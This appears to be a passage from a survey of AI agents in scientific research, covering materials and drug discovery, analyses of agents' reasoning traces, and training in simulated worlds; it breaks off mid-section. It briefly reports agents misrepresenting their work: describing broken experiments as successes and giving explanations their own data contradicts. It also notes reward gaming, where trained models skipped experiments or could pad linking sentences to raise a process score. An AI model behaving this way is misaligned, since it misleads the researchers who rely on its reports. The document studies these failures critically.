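Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, used Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think to write recipes for growing single-layer films of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂. All three grew on the first attempt. Haozhe Wang's team at Duke University grew the films, and Wang's students had expected to spend months more reading papers and trying out settings, according to an interview with Wang in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026).

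The model had a lot of information to work with. According to 孙, it combined published papers with a description of the equipment in Wang's laboratory. Growing MoS₂ is a well-studied problem, and *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis* (2026) systematically reviews published methods for it. Wang's team found that many published results depend on a particular piece of equipment or on one group's habits, so copying a recipe often fails. Adapting recipes to a given furnace takes skill, but all three materials were already well known, so nobody discovered a new one. People still loaded the samples by hand. TechFeed reports that crystals from the fast recipes were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised ones, and that Schmidgall does not know whether the recipes would work in another laboratory.

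The same project had much more trouble with a MXene, a type of layered material that chemists usually make by a hazardous etching process. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several cooperating agents, had to find a safer route. According to TechFeed, this work led to a layered material similar to the target after 25 rounds of human feedback. Schmidgall and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to confirm its atomic structure. The contrast between the two cases fits the idea that first attempts succeed mainly where other people have already published most of the answer, but two cases are too few to prove it.

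Drug research has also had first-round successes. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs worked and the five had been divided at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. People may also do some of the selection. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that when researchers tested Co-Scientist's ideas for treating leukaemia, experts guided the work and prioritised the experiments.

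The discovery of the antibiotic halicin is an older and clearer example, though it did not involve a language model. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how well 2,335 molecules stopped the growth of the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. The network ranked about 6,000 other compounds, most of them drugs or former drug candidates. The researchers tested 99 of the top-ranked compounds, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One of these was halicin, once studied as a possible diabetes treatment. Its structure is unlike that of existing antibiotics, and it treated infections in mice.

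By the standard used here, halicin was a single-pass discovery in an empirical science, so it refutes the claim that discovery always needs iteration. It does not show that a model can do without experiments, because the network depended on 2,335 measurements. But the researchers could make all of those measurements in advance, and the network chose none of them. The screening of the 99 compounds was best-of-N, with people picking halicin from the hits.

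Protein design now works in a similar way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), a general language model designed proteins to attach to five targets, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs bound their targets. If designs succeed independently at that rate, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance that at least one will bind. A laboratory that can run 20 tests in parallel therefore has little need for feedback to find a first binder, though it might want feedback to turn a weak binder into a strong one.

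### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Some recent systems adapt to their results, but public accounts of them do not separate the findings by round. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies yeast. King's group has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot that once screened drug compounds. The researchers gave the system information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. It then identifies questions, recommends experiments and revises its understanding as results come in. Poltorak (2026), in *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment*, describes an agent from Northeastern University that sets up and runs X-ray experiments and can change its approach partway through. Both are evidence that an agent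 can run the loop in a real laboratory, but how much the loop improves the findings remains unknown.

Even when a campaign reports its rounds, the later ones differ from the first in other ways besides feedback, including the number of attempts. If GPT-5 had learned nothing at Ginkgo and every step had drawn more mixtures from the same pool, each mixture so far would be equally likely to be the best. Step 1 added 1,656 mixtures to the 7,502 from Step 0, so it would have had an 18% chance of setting a new record. All five later steps did set new records, and the chance of that happening without learning would have been about 1 in 1,700.

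More attempts alone therefore cannot explain the falling cost. The rest of the improvement could have come from the DNA, the extract, the ingredients or the published recipe as easily as from the model's use of its results. Steps 1 and 4 were the only ones where little changed except the results the model had to work from, and their record low costs are much weaker evidence of learning. Without any learning, Step 1 would have had an 18% chance of beating Step 0's lowest cost, and Step 4 a 57% chance of beating Step 3's. The typical cost at each step would be a better guide than the lowest, because testing more mixtures does not by itself reduce it. However, it could understate learning if the model deliberately tried risky mixtures to learn from them.

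The same caution applies to the six compounds made with ARROWS³ after their first recipes failed. If each recipe had a 6% chance of success, trying five more for each of the 23 failed targets, chosen without looking at any results, would also have produced about a quarter of them. A 6% rate is not implausible, since 30% of all the recipes tested in the campaign produced their targets, though these 23 were the difficult ones. Better evidence for feedback comes from individual reactions such as the one that made CaFe₂P₂O₉, where the record shows what had gone wrong and how the next recipe avoided it.

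Noisy measurements can also make a mixture look best by chance, as noisy scores did with the scaffolds for competition mathematics. In Ginkgo's first step, repeated measurements of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, until staff changed the stock solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%. Both OpenAI campaigns guarded against chance results by retesting their best mixtures at a larger scale. Retesting confirms that a recipe is good, but it can't show how the system found it.

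Human help is the hardest difference to remove, since people tend to step in when results suggest they should. Ginkgo's staff improved the measurements after GPT-5 wrote in its notebook that they were inconsistent, and bought ingredients at its request. Having a model and people iterate together may well be the best way to run a laboratory today, but it can't show that the model iterates well on its own.

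A control arm would have needed only a small share of the 480 plates. At Step 4, for example, Ginkgo could have given 31 of the 62 plates to a second copy of GPT-5 that had the same ingredients, tools and published recipe but none of the campaign's own results. Both copies would have used the same extract and DNA and made the same number of attempts. The difference between their typical mixtures would have measured how much the earlier results helped the model.

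## What agents do with evidence: studies of their working records

A control arm can show that earlier results did not help an agent, but not why. The agent may have misread the results, forgotten them or never looked at them. Its trace can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers have examined hundreds of traces to study how agents handle evidence.

### From a trace to a graph

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) and two simple scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls in a single stream of text, while in the other it calls tools through a structured interface.

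Four of the domains mostly require an agent to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to infer the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the resistors in a circuit. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls in between. The agents were much better at procedures than at inference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every task that involved building a model of a catalyst's surface, but it scored at most 28% on identifying ions when there were 15 or more candidates.

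To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of the ReAct traces, apparently 626 of them. It marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment (an interpretation of a result) or a commitment to an answer, then drew links between the steps. A test can address a hypothesis, evidence can inform a judgment, a judgment can contradict a hypothesis, and a later hypothesis can replace an earlier one. Each label and link needed a supporting quotation from the trace. A program then searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as an "untested claim", which is a hypothesis with no link to a test, and "evidence non-uptake", which is a result that leads to no further step.

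The table shows part of a trace in which Claude had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms the molecule has in each kind of position.

| Step in the trace | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The compound is an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| Simulate the spectrum of that ester | Test | Tests the hypothesis |
| One simulated signal comes from six hydrogens, but the matching measured signal comes from three | Evidence | Result of the test |
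| "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgment | Informed by the evidence, contradicts the hypothesis |
| Simulations can have errors, and the other signals fit | Judgment | |
| Submit the isopropyl ester as the answer | Commitment | |

This trace has no link from the hypothesis to a revised one, so it contains a "contradiction without repair". The agent's excuse was poor, because a simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place but doesn't change the fact that the isopropyl group has six such hydrogens. In another trace, the agent fetched a list of 20 possible structures that included the right one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list.

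### What the rates measure

Ríos-García and colleagues found such faults in most traces. The table shows the percentage of traces in which each pattern appears.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Beliefs never updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
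| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The 68% in the first row is a share of traces, not of evidence. One unused result seems to be enough for a trace to count, so long traces are more likely to qualify. If an agent uses 95% of its results, a trace with 20 results will have at least one unused 64% of the time. The labelling rules also treat every reply from a tool as evidence, even a confirmation that a file has been saved. This may be why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%). Claude was the most successful of the three models and had the highest rate of unused evidence, which is hard to explain if the rate measures poor reasoning.

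A trace in which beliefs never change is not necessarily faulty either, because the first hypothesis may have been right. It would be more useful to know how often agents revised a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. The study gives only a rough idea of this. Evidence led Claude to a new hypothesis in 41% of its traces, and a contradiction went unrepaired in 23%. For GPT-4o the figures were 21% and 24%. (Another passage in the paper's appendix puts revision after refutation at only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, without explaining the difference. The higher figures fit the overall rate of 26%.)

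Untested claims appeared in 63% of traces in the domains that required hypotheses, which looks more serious, but the label covers a wide range of behaviour. In the paper's example, the agent inferred several parts of a molecule from its NMR spectrum and then asked for a mass spectrum instead of testing the inference directly. A chemist might well have done the same. Agents also rarely ran independent tests, which is harder to justify, though one good test is enough on some tasks.

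The results also depend on the accuracy of the labels, and particularly on whether any are missing. Claude was instructed to leave out any label or link it was unsure of, and most of the faults are missing links, so a cautious labeller finds more faults. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with the labels 95.7% of the time, but they seem to have marked existing labels as correct or incorrect, which would not reveal links that Claude had missed. Some of the traces Claude labelled were also its own.

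Even perfect labels would describe only what the model wrote. A model can use a result without mentioning it, and it can write a sensible account of its evidence after choosing an answer for other reasons. A flawed trace is therefore a reason to suspect a flawed process, but it isn't proof. A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's choices change, as in the shuffled gene screens. The shuffling made no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger evidence that it wasn't using its results than a failure to mention them would be.

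### Whether the model or the scaffold is at fault

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these faults to the base model and say that improving scaffolds alone cannot fix them. As part of their argument, they tested each model on the facts and inferences that each domain requires, to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability there. They then fitted a formula that predicts an agent's success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the formula explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

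The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% share to the base model, while the main text attributes it to measured reasoning ability. An appendix gives a share of 45.2% for the model, with knowledge and reasoning combined. The numbers are close, but they support different conclusions. Unsurprisingly, a model that answers questions about a domain well tends to succeed there. None of these figures shows that the faults in the graphs caused the failures.

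The 1.5% is also weak evidence of what scaffolds can do. As a share of variation, it depends on how much the models and scaffolds differ, and this study compared three very unequal models with two basic scaffolds. It is also an average over all the models, which can hide large effects on one of them. Switching from ReAct to structured tool calls raised the share of tasks GPT-OSS solved from 0% to 100% for building surfaces and from 0% to 80% for predicting the properties of materials. Formatting errors affected 41% of GPT-OSS's traces and seem to have done the most harm in its ReAct runs.

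The graphs come only from ReAct traces, so they cannot show whether the same faults persist under another scaffold. Two experts marked 773 traces by hand, covering both ReAct and structured tool calls, but only for Claude and GPT-4o. In Claude's traces, they marked 240 statements of a plan under ReAct and 34 under structured tool calls. The scaffold evidently affects what a model writes down, whether or not it affects how the model uses evidence.

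A further experiment used tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and began each new attempt with steps from an earlier one. The researchers supplied either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, and reran every tool call so that the agent would start from a real situation. When the task was to build a machine-learning model, the first one or two steps of a successful attempt were enough to raise the success rate. Only a nearly complete successful attempt raised it when the task was to identify molecules and ions or to plan a synthesis.

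Success rose sharply when agents received nearly complete successful reasoning. The abstract says the faults persist even then, but the experiment measured success, not faults. Success may have risen simply because the last steps of identifying a molecule nearly reveal the answer. The first steps are often routine, such as requesting a spectrum, and the agent would probably have taken them anyway.

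Steps from failed attempts are more informative about whether agents revise their beliefs. When agents identifying molecules or ions were given most of the steps from a failed attempt, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. A good investigator would have noticed the mistake and gone back more often. In the ion tasks, though, the earlier steps had also used up some of a limited sample, so agents may not have been able to recover fully even if they noticed the mistake.

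Other researchers have tried to repair the process with a scaffold. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work and went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never stated a belief and then updated it. When a protocol required it to record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs, the agent completed the whole cycle and tied each change of belief to a particular result. *EvoSCM* (2026) cites the findings of Ríos-García and colleagues as a reason to have the agent write its beliefs as an executable causal model whose predictions experiments can contradict. A more complete record is not by itself an improvement, because the agent may be adding entries only because they are required. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence, since their tree of hypotheses led agents to recover more of the altered laws of physics without any change to the models'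 parameters.

### Whether reasoning must become a training target

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process behind these agents' results cannot justify those results until developers train reasoning itself. This is a reasonable hypothesis about training, but they did not test it, because they trained no models. Their own table gives some grounds for doubt, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs after refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers say that standards for handling evidence do not currently guide the training of base models. If so, some other part of training produced the difference, and more of that training might improve belief revision further.

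Newer models have overtaken all three models in the study, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly matched a purpose-built program on single questions in simulated worlds. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested belief revision more directly. The researchers invented classes of proteins with random properties, gave models a starting probability for each class, and compared the models' updated probabilities with those from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Models that answered without first reasoning generally violated the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the right probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close to the right probabilities in cases that have no exact formula.

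This result shows that newer models can update beliefs when a problem spells out the hypotheses and how each one produces results. The agent with the isopropyl ester had a different problem, because it recognised the contradiction without any calculation and then explained it away. A model that applies Bayes' rule very well could still do this, so the result weakens the case for special training but doesn't remove it.

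Training on the graphs also carries a risk. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that their tasks could provide rewards for the reasoning process. If the reward depended on the links a labeller found, a model could raise its score by writing more sentences that connect results to hypotheses, whether or not the results had influenced it.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026) argues in *Position* that the usual practice of judging agents by their answers is not enough. The argument draws on 28 runs in which agents had to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated particle detector in ice. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

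Five agents using Claude Opus 4.6 received only the open question. Three of them calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. This share also separated the particles at 10 metres, where it was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that an electron produces a compact shower of particles and therefore a sharper burst of early light.

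That explanation is wrong, because muons have more early light when it is measured in nanoseconds. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, which made a few very late arrivals more likely. If nearly all the light arrives within 10 nanoseconds and one photon arrives at 40, the first quarter of the event's duration includes almost all the light, however sharp the initial burst was. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were about equal, the share of light in the first quarter was 0.51 for both particles, so the measure could not tell them apart.

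Eulig classified 4 of the 20 runs with Claude, and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models, as reaching the correct answer with the wrong mechanism. Since one person classified the runs and all of them used one simulation, the study shows that this failure exists but not how common it is. Five agents also received a false hint that electrons would produce more early light, and all five rejected it after looking at their data. Agents seem to find it easier to reject someone else's mistake than to notice their own, since one of the five then defended a different measure by claiming that muon arrival times spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, when its own table listed 6.73.

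There is still a good case for judging agents by outcomes, because it takes little work and fluent writing cannot influence the score. The neural network that picked out halicin gave no reasons, yet the antibiotic worked in mice. Eulig accepts that checking the answer is enough when the conditions of use match those of the test. But scientific claims usually cover untested conditions, and a correct answer at 10 metres may not be evidence of a correct one at 25.

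One can often check an agent's explanation without grading its reasoning. Eulig uses the explanation to predict the result at a distance that the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with the simulation. This caught four of the seven wrong mechanisms. Eulig found the other three only by recalculating the data with the known good measure, which would not be available for a real discovery. Eulig also designed both checks after seeing the cases, so their success rate on new ones is unknown. Still, the first check is attractive because it tests the explanation against experimental results instead of judging how the agent reached it.

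### Research with no known answer

Some research questions have no answer to check against. For its open-ended tasks, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a collection of 800 labelled traces, judges whether the agent's process was rigorous and self-consistent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used expert reviewers who already knew the question well. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and computing time for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed what the agents had written.

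The reviewers scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents did worse once results went against those hypotheses. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Within 14 hours, the agent had considered and rejected six approaches, mostly based on small or artificial tests. Although it had 110 hours left, it never resumed the search for a detector and instead argued that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

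These agents dropped hypotheses after tests that were too weak to justify it, and then held on to the negative conclusion. The agent with the isopropyl ester, by contrast, held on to its favourite hypothesis. These agents would probably score well on a count of revisions after refutation. But whether a revision is good depends on the strength of the evidence behind it, which a graph of links does not record.

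The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both spent less than half of their budget for model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, using a different scaffold, made a second attempt at the detector question. It improved on the first attempt by testing its ideas on real data, but its experiments were still weak and it ended with a negative result. This makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused the problems.

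Two questions are a very small sample, and newer models have since overtaken both of those tested. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced their reading of the logs. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on one line of thought.

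They found no significant attempts to game the score, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data contradicted them. This seems to be progress from the results in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four projects with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three of those projects failed, and the agents described some plainly broken experiments as successes.

### Whether people do better

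Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they did not label any human traces. Chemists also look at results and move on without writing down what they concluded, and they sometimes explain away a signal that does not fit. A fair comparison would require recording chemists as they think aloud on the same tasks and labelling the recordings by the same rules. Until then, the rates can be used to compare agents with each other but not with scientists.

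Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, do compare models with people, though on proposing hypotheses rather than revising them. They drew on 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each they extracted the puzzle that the authors had set out to solve, removed the authors' hypotheses, and asked 26 models to propose their own. They then counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect people might expect is absent. (The null hypothesis of a statistical test is different, because researchers usually hope to reject it.)

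Authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where authors proposed one, no model did. An investigator who never considers that an effect might be absent is less likely to design the experiment that would show it. The comparison may favor people somewhat, because authors usually write their papers after seeing the results, while the models saw only the puzzle.

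One possible cause is that training teaches models to please their users, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. Bao and colleagues also point to the shortage of null results in the literature that models learn from.

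## Training in simulated worlds with a known answer

Simulated worlds let developers try the training in scientific reasoning that Ríos-García and colleagues call for with few resources. The program that runs each world can verify thousands of attempts, and developers can hold some worlds out of training to test whether an improvement carries over to them.

A model may score higher after training because it writes its actions in the required format more often, finishes before it runs out of tokens, chooses more informative experiments, or draws better conclusions from the results. Better formatting is useful but doesn't mean that the model has become better at iteration. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which of these the model has learned.

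### How a model learns from its own attempts

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests language models on a version of psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle. The model receives three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 12, −36 and −36. It proposes other triples, gets feedback on whether each one fits, and states its guess at the rule. In the invented example below, the rule is that all three numbers are even, and a model makes eight attempts.

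| Attempt | Tests and answers | Announced rule | Reward | Expert iteration | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 10: yes; 3, 5, 8: no; 2, 4, 5: no | All even | 1 | Kept | +0.75 |
| 2 | None | All even | 1 | Kept | +0.75 |
| 3 | Same as attempt 1 | The sum is even | 0 | Discarded | −0.25 |
| 4 | 24, 12, −12: yes; 60, 0, 36: yes | All multiples of 12 | 0 | Discarded | −0.25 |
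| 5 | No test in the required format | None | 0 | Discarded | −0.25 |
| 6–8 | Much like attempt 4 | Other wrong rules | 0 | Discarded | −0.25 each |

In expert iteration, developers train the model to reproduce what it wrote in its successful attempts, the same way it originally learned to predict text. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Attempts 1 and 2 count equally, and the six failures are not used.

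Group-relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also learns from failures. It compares each attempt with the others at the same puzzle. The average reward in this group is 2/8, or 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To prevent abrupt changes, it limits how much each update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting far from where it started.

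The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that this gives extra weight to puzzles that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. The division doubles the advantages when half the attempts succeed but triples them when only one in eight does. Some developers therefore leave this step out.

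Neither method accounts for why an attempt succeeded. Attempt 2 was a guess but earns as much credit as attempt 1. In attempt 3, the model ran the right experiments but overlooked that 3, 5 and 8 have an even sum. That attempt receives the same penalty as attempt 5, in which the model ran no experiments. Over many puzzles, careful testing should succeed more often than guessing, so training should come to favour it. But this works only if careful testing raises the success rate and the model sometimes succeeds. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and expert iteration has no successful attempts to train on.

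It is also unclear how much these methods add to what a model can already do. In *DeepSeekMath*, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the answer a 7-billion-parameter model gave most often over several tries was more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one try was correct did not improve. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

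### Expert iteration on Openhagen Worlds

Lorup used expert iteration to train Concise-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the easier tier of Openhagen Worlds. The first three rounds covered 12 families of puzzles and used only the model's own successes, 179 in total. The next four covered 23 families and added 1,699 of the model's own successes and 167 from two stronger models. Training excluded three of the central families.

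On new puzzles from the twelve trained families, the success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. Part of this gain came from better formatting, as the share of attempts that ended without a legal action fell from 9.0% to 1.6% across all the families in the suite. The largest gain was in group testing, where the agent looks for a contaminated sample. The untrained model had ended 59% of its group testing attempts without a legal action. Group testing made up only 46 of the 837 test puzzles but about 22 of the 49 additional successes. Success on the other eleven families still rose by 3.4 percentage points, so the model probably learned something besides the format.

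Success on the three held-out families rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. All of the gain came from counterfeit coin and mechanism discrimination, and the model never solved a puzzle in the third family, automaton learning. In counterfeit coin, 29% of the untrained model's attempts ended without a legal action, so better formatting may again explain some of the improvement. Formatting cannot explain the gain in mechanism discrimination, where none of the untrained model's attempts ended that way. Success on those puzzles hardly depends on which experiments the model chooses, so the gain more likely reflects better inference. But the gain was only 7 more successes in 72 puzzles and could be due to chance.

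A smaller study with Qwen3.8-27B gives better evidence of transfer. After two rounds of training on its own successes, the model solved 46 of the 72 held-out counterfeit-coin puzzles, up from 24. It had made no formatting errors on them before training, so it must have learned to choose or interpret weighings better. Yet its success on the twelve trained families rose by only 1.9 points, which is within chance. It is odd for a model to improve more on puzzles it never practised, and the study had only three held-out families, one of which showed no change, so the result needs repeating.

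The training helped most where the 9B model already had some success. Its score rose in all ten of the central families where it had solved anything beforehand. In the five where it had solved nothing, it gained at most one success each, even though some of these had much more room for improvement. Expert iteration trains the model to copy successful attempts, so it can't help where there are none.

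Training seems to have taught the model to skip the experiment in one family. Some causal puzzles ask for the joint effect of two variables, which the agent should measure by intervening on them. The model answered 5 of 23 such questions from passive observations alone before training, and 19 of 24 afterwards. An estimate made this way falls within the permitted error 7–16% of the time, about as often as the model succeeded in that family by any method, so experimenting properly brought it little more reward than not experimenting. Lorup recommends keeping only the successes in which the agent ran the relevant experiment, which would add a simple process requirement to the outcome reward.

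### Reinforcement learning on simulated laboratory work

Lorup also trained the 9B model on laboratory worlds outside the suite, using group-relative optimisation without dividing by the standard deviation. In a replication world, the agent reads a claim about a treatment and the data behind it, and must work out what counts as an independent unit. For example, if researchers gave a drug to two cages of five mice and a placebo to two others, the experiment has four units, not twenty. The agent decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to call the evidence insufficient. It then plans and runs a replication within a budget and decides again. The verifier gives a reward of 1 only if every decision applies the laboratory's stated rule to a correct analysis.

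Training began with a short warm-up on the model's own attempts. Each of the 16 updates then used 24 new worlds, with eight attempts at each, and the run took about nine hours on one GPU. A second run replaced a third of the replication worlds with method-comparison worlds, where the agent must find out whether two ways of measuring patient samples are interchangeable. The table shows results on held-out worlds of both kinds and on a broader test of laboratory data analysis, which includes seven tasks with real data.

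| Model | Replication (%) | Method comparison (%) | Broader analysis (%) | Real-data tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model before reinforcement learning | 22.1 | 14.1 | 50.1 | 6 of 7 |
| Trained on replication only | 72.1 | 12.5 | 60.5 | 4 of 7 |
| Trained on both | 58.3 | 32.8 | 60.9 | 5 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 44.6 | 35.9 | 84.9 | 6 of 7 |

The gain on replication is very large for 16 updates, and the test worlds shared no studies or data with the training worlds. But the skill hardly transferred to other tasks. The model improved at method comparison only when it practised that task, and training on replication did not help, even though both tasks involve planning measurements and analysing the results.

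The gain on the broader test came from answering more questions in the required format and within the token limit. The share of questions that the model answered this way rose from 81% to 98%. Its accuracy on the 505 questions that it answered both before and after training stayed at about 64%, so this test shows no sign of better inference. The replication scores do not show whether the gain there came from better inference or from following the format and token limit more often, and Lorup does not claim that the model learned to identify the right unit.

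DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appears to do worse than the trained model on replication, but there it was held to the small model's token limits. On the broader analysis, it could write up to 24,000 tokens per call, twice as many as the 9B models, and it stayed far ahead.

Before the runs, Lorup registered several checks for any loss of other abilities. One allowed the trained model to solve at most one fewer real-data task than the starting model. The model trained on replication alone failed this check by solving two fewer. After 12 updates it had solved six of the seven tasks and scored 0.586 on a set of workflows built from published cancer studies, but after 16 updates that score was 0.454. Meanwhile, its replication score rose from 64.6% to 72.1%. The model may have been fitting the simulated worlds too closely by the end, but with seven tasks and one training run, the decline could also be noise.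 The planned main test, on complete workflows with real data, has not yet been scored.

### Rewarding the choice of experiment

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) rewarded each experiment by its expected information gain instead of rewarding only the final answer. They trained a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, on Twenty Questions, a game in which the player identifies a hidden animal by asking questions.

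At each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a question. Another model, GPT-5, estimates how likely each answer would be for each of 200 animals on a fixed list. A program then computes the question's expected information gain, which is the reward. If 80 of the 200 were mammals, the reward for asking at the start whether the animal is a mammal would be 0.97 bits. The reward for asking whether it is a zebra would be about 0.05 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. The group-relative algorithm applies the reward to both the reasoning and the question.

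Using the expected gain matters because a bad question can yield a large gain by luck. If the animal happens to be a zebra, the zebra question yields 7.6 bits. When Kriz and colleagues rewarded the actual gain, the trained model found 34.0% of held-out animals, compared with 43.3% when they rewarded the expected gain. The expected gain also worked better for plants and countries, but not for celebrities.

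Before this training, the original model solved fewer games in all four categories when it reasoned before each question. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the original model on plants. The version trained to reason did best in every category, even though it had practised only on animals. Its questions were also the most informative on animals, plants and countries, which indicates that it chose better questions and did not just make better final guesses. Choosing questions is hard to separate completely from inference here, because choosing a good next question requires knowing what the earlier answers have ruled out.

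A test on simulated medical interviews separates them better. Kriz and colleagues trained a new copy of the model on a medical version of the game, with diseases from three specialties. The trained copy then asked a simulated patient five questions, and a separate GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the conversation. Since the same model made every diagnosis, any improvement had to come from the questions. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on dermatology cases whose diagnoses were not in the training, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties that the training had not covered. These are gains of four cases in 95 and five in 92, so either could be due to chance. The training game was already about diseases, so the skill did not have to carry over from animals to medicine, although the paper describes the result as transfer from Twenty Questions.

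The reward also depends on the list of hypotheses. When the list contained 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, asking whether the animal was a mammal earned no reward, since the answer was always yes. The model trained with the mammal list solved 16.7% of animal games instead of 41.3%, and it did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal. In real research, where the true explanation may not be on the list, such a reward could discourage the experiments that would show it is missing.

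Looking only one step ahead also gives no credit to preparatory experiments such as calibration runs. To test whether looking two steps ahead helps, Kriz and colleagues built a small diagnosis game with 32 diseases. One test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which of the other tests will be informative. A model rewarded one step ahead preferred immediately informative tests and identified 30.2% of diseases after five tests. A model rewarded two steps ahead learned to run the preparatory test first and identified 75.0%. In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking further ahead helped only slightly.

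*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) offers an alternative that needs no list. The method rewards a question by how much the answer raises the log probability that the model gives to the true solution, so going from 1% to 4% gives a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. This is simpler, but it relies on the model's own beliefs, and a model that misreads an answer will also misjudge how useful the question was.

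### Whether worked examples can teach a search

Another approach is to write out how an expert program solves a problem and train a model on the text. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with a 30-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. On four kinds that can be solved by direct calculation, such as writing Roman numerals or converting units, the model solved about 99% or more of new puzzles.

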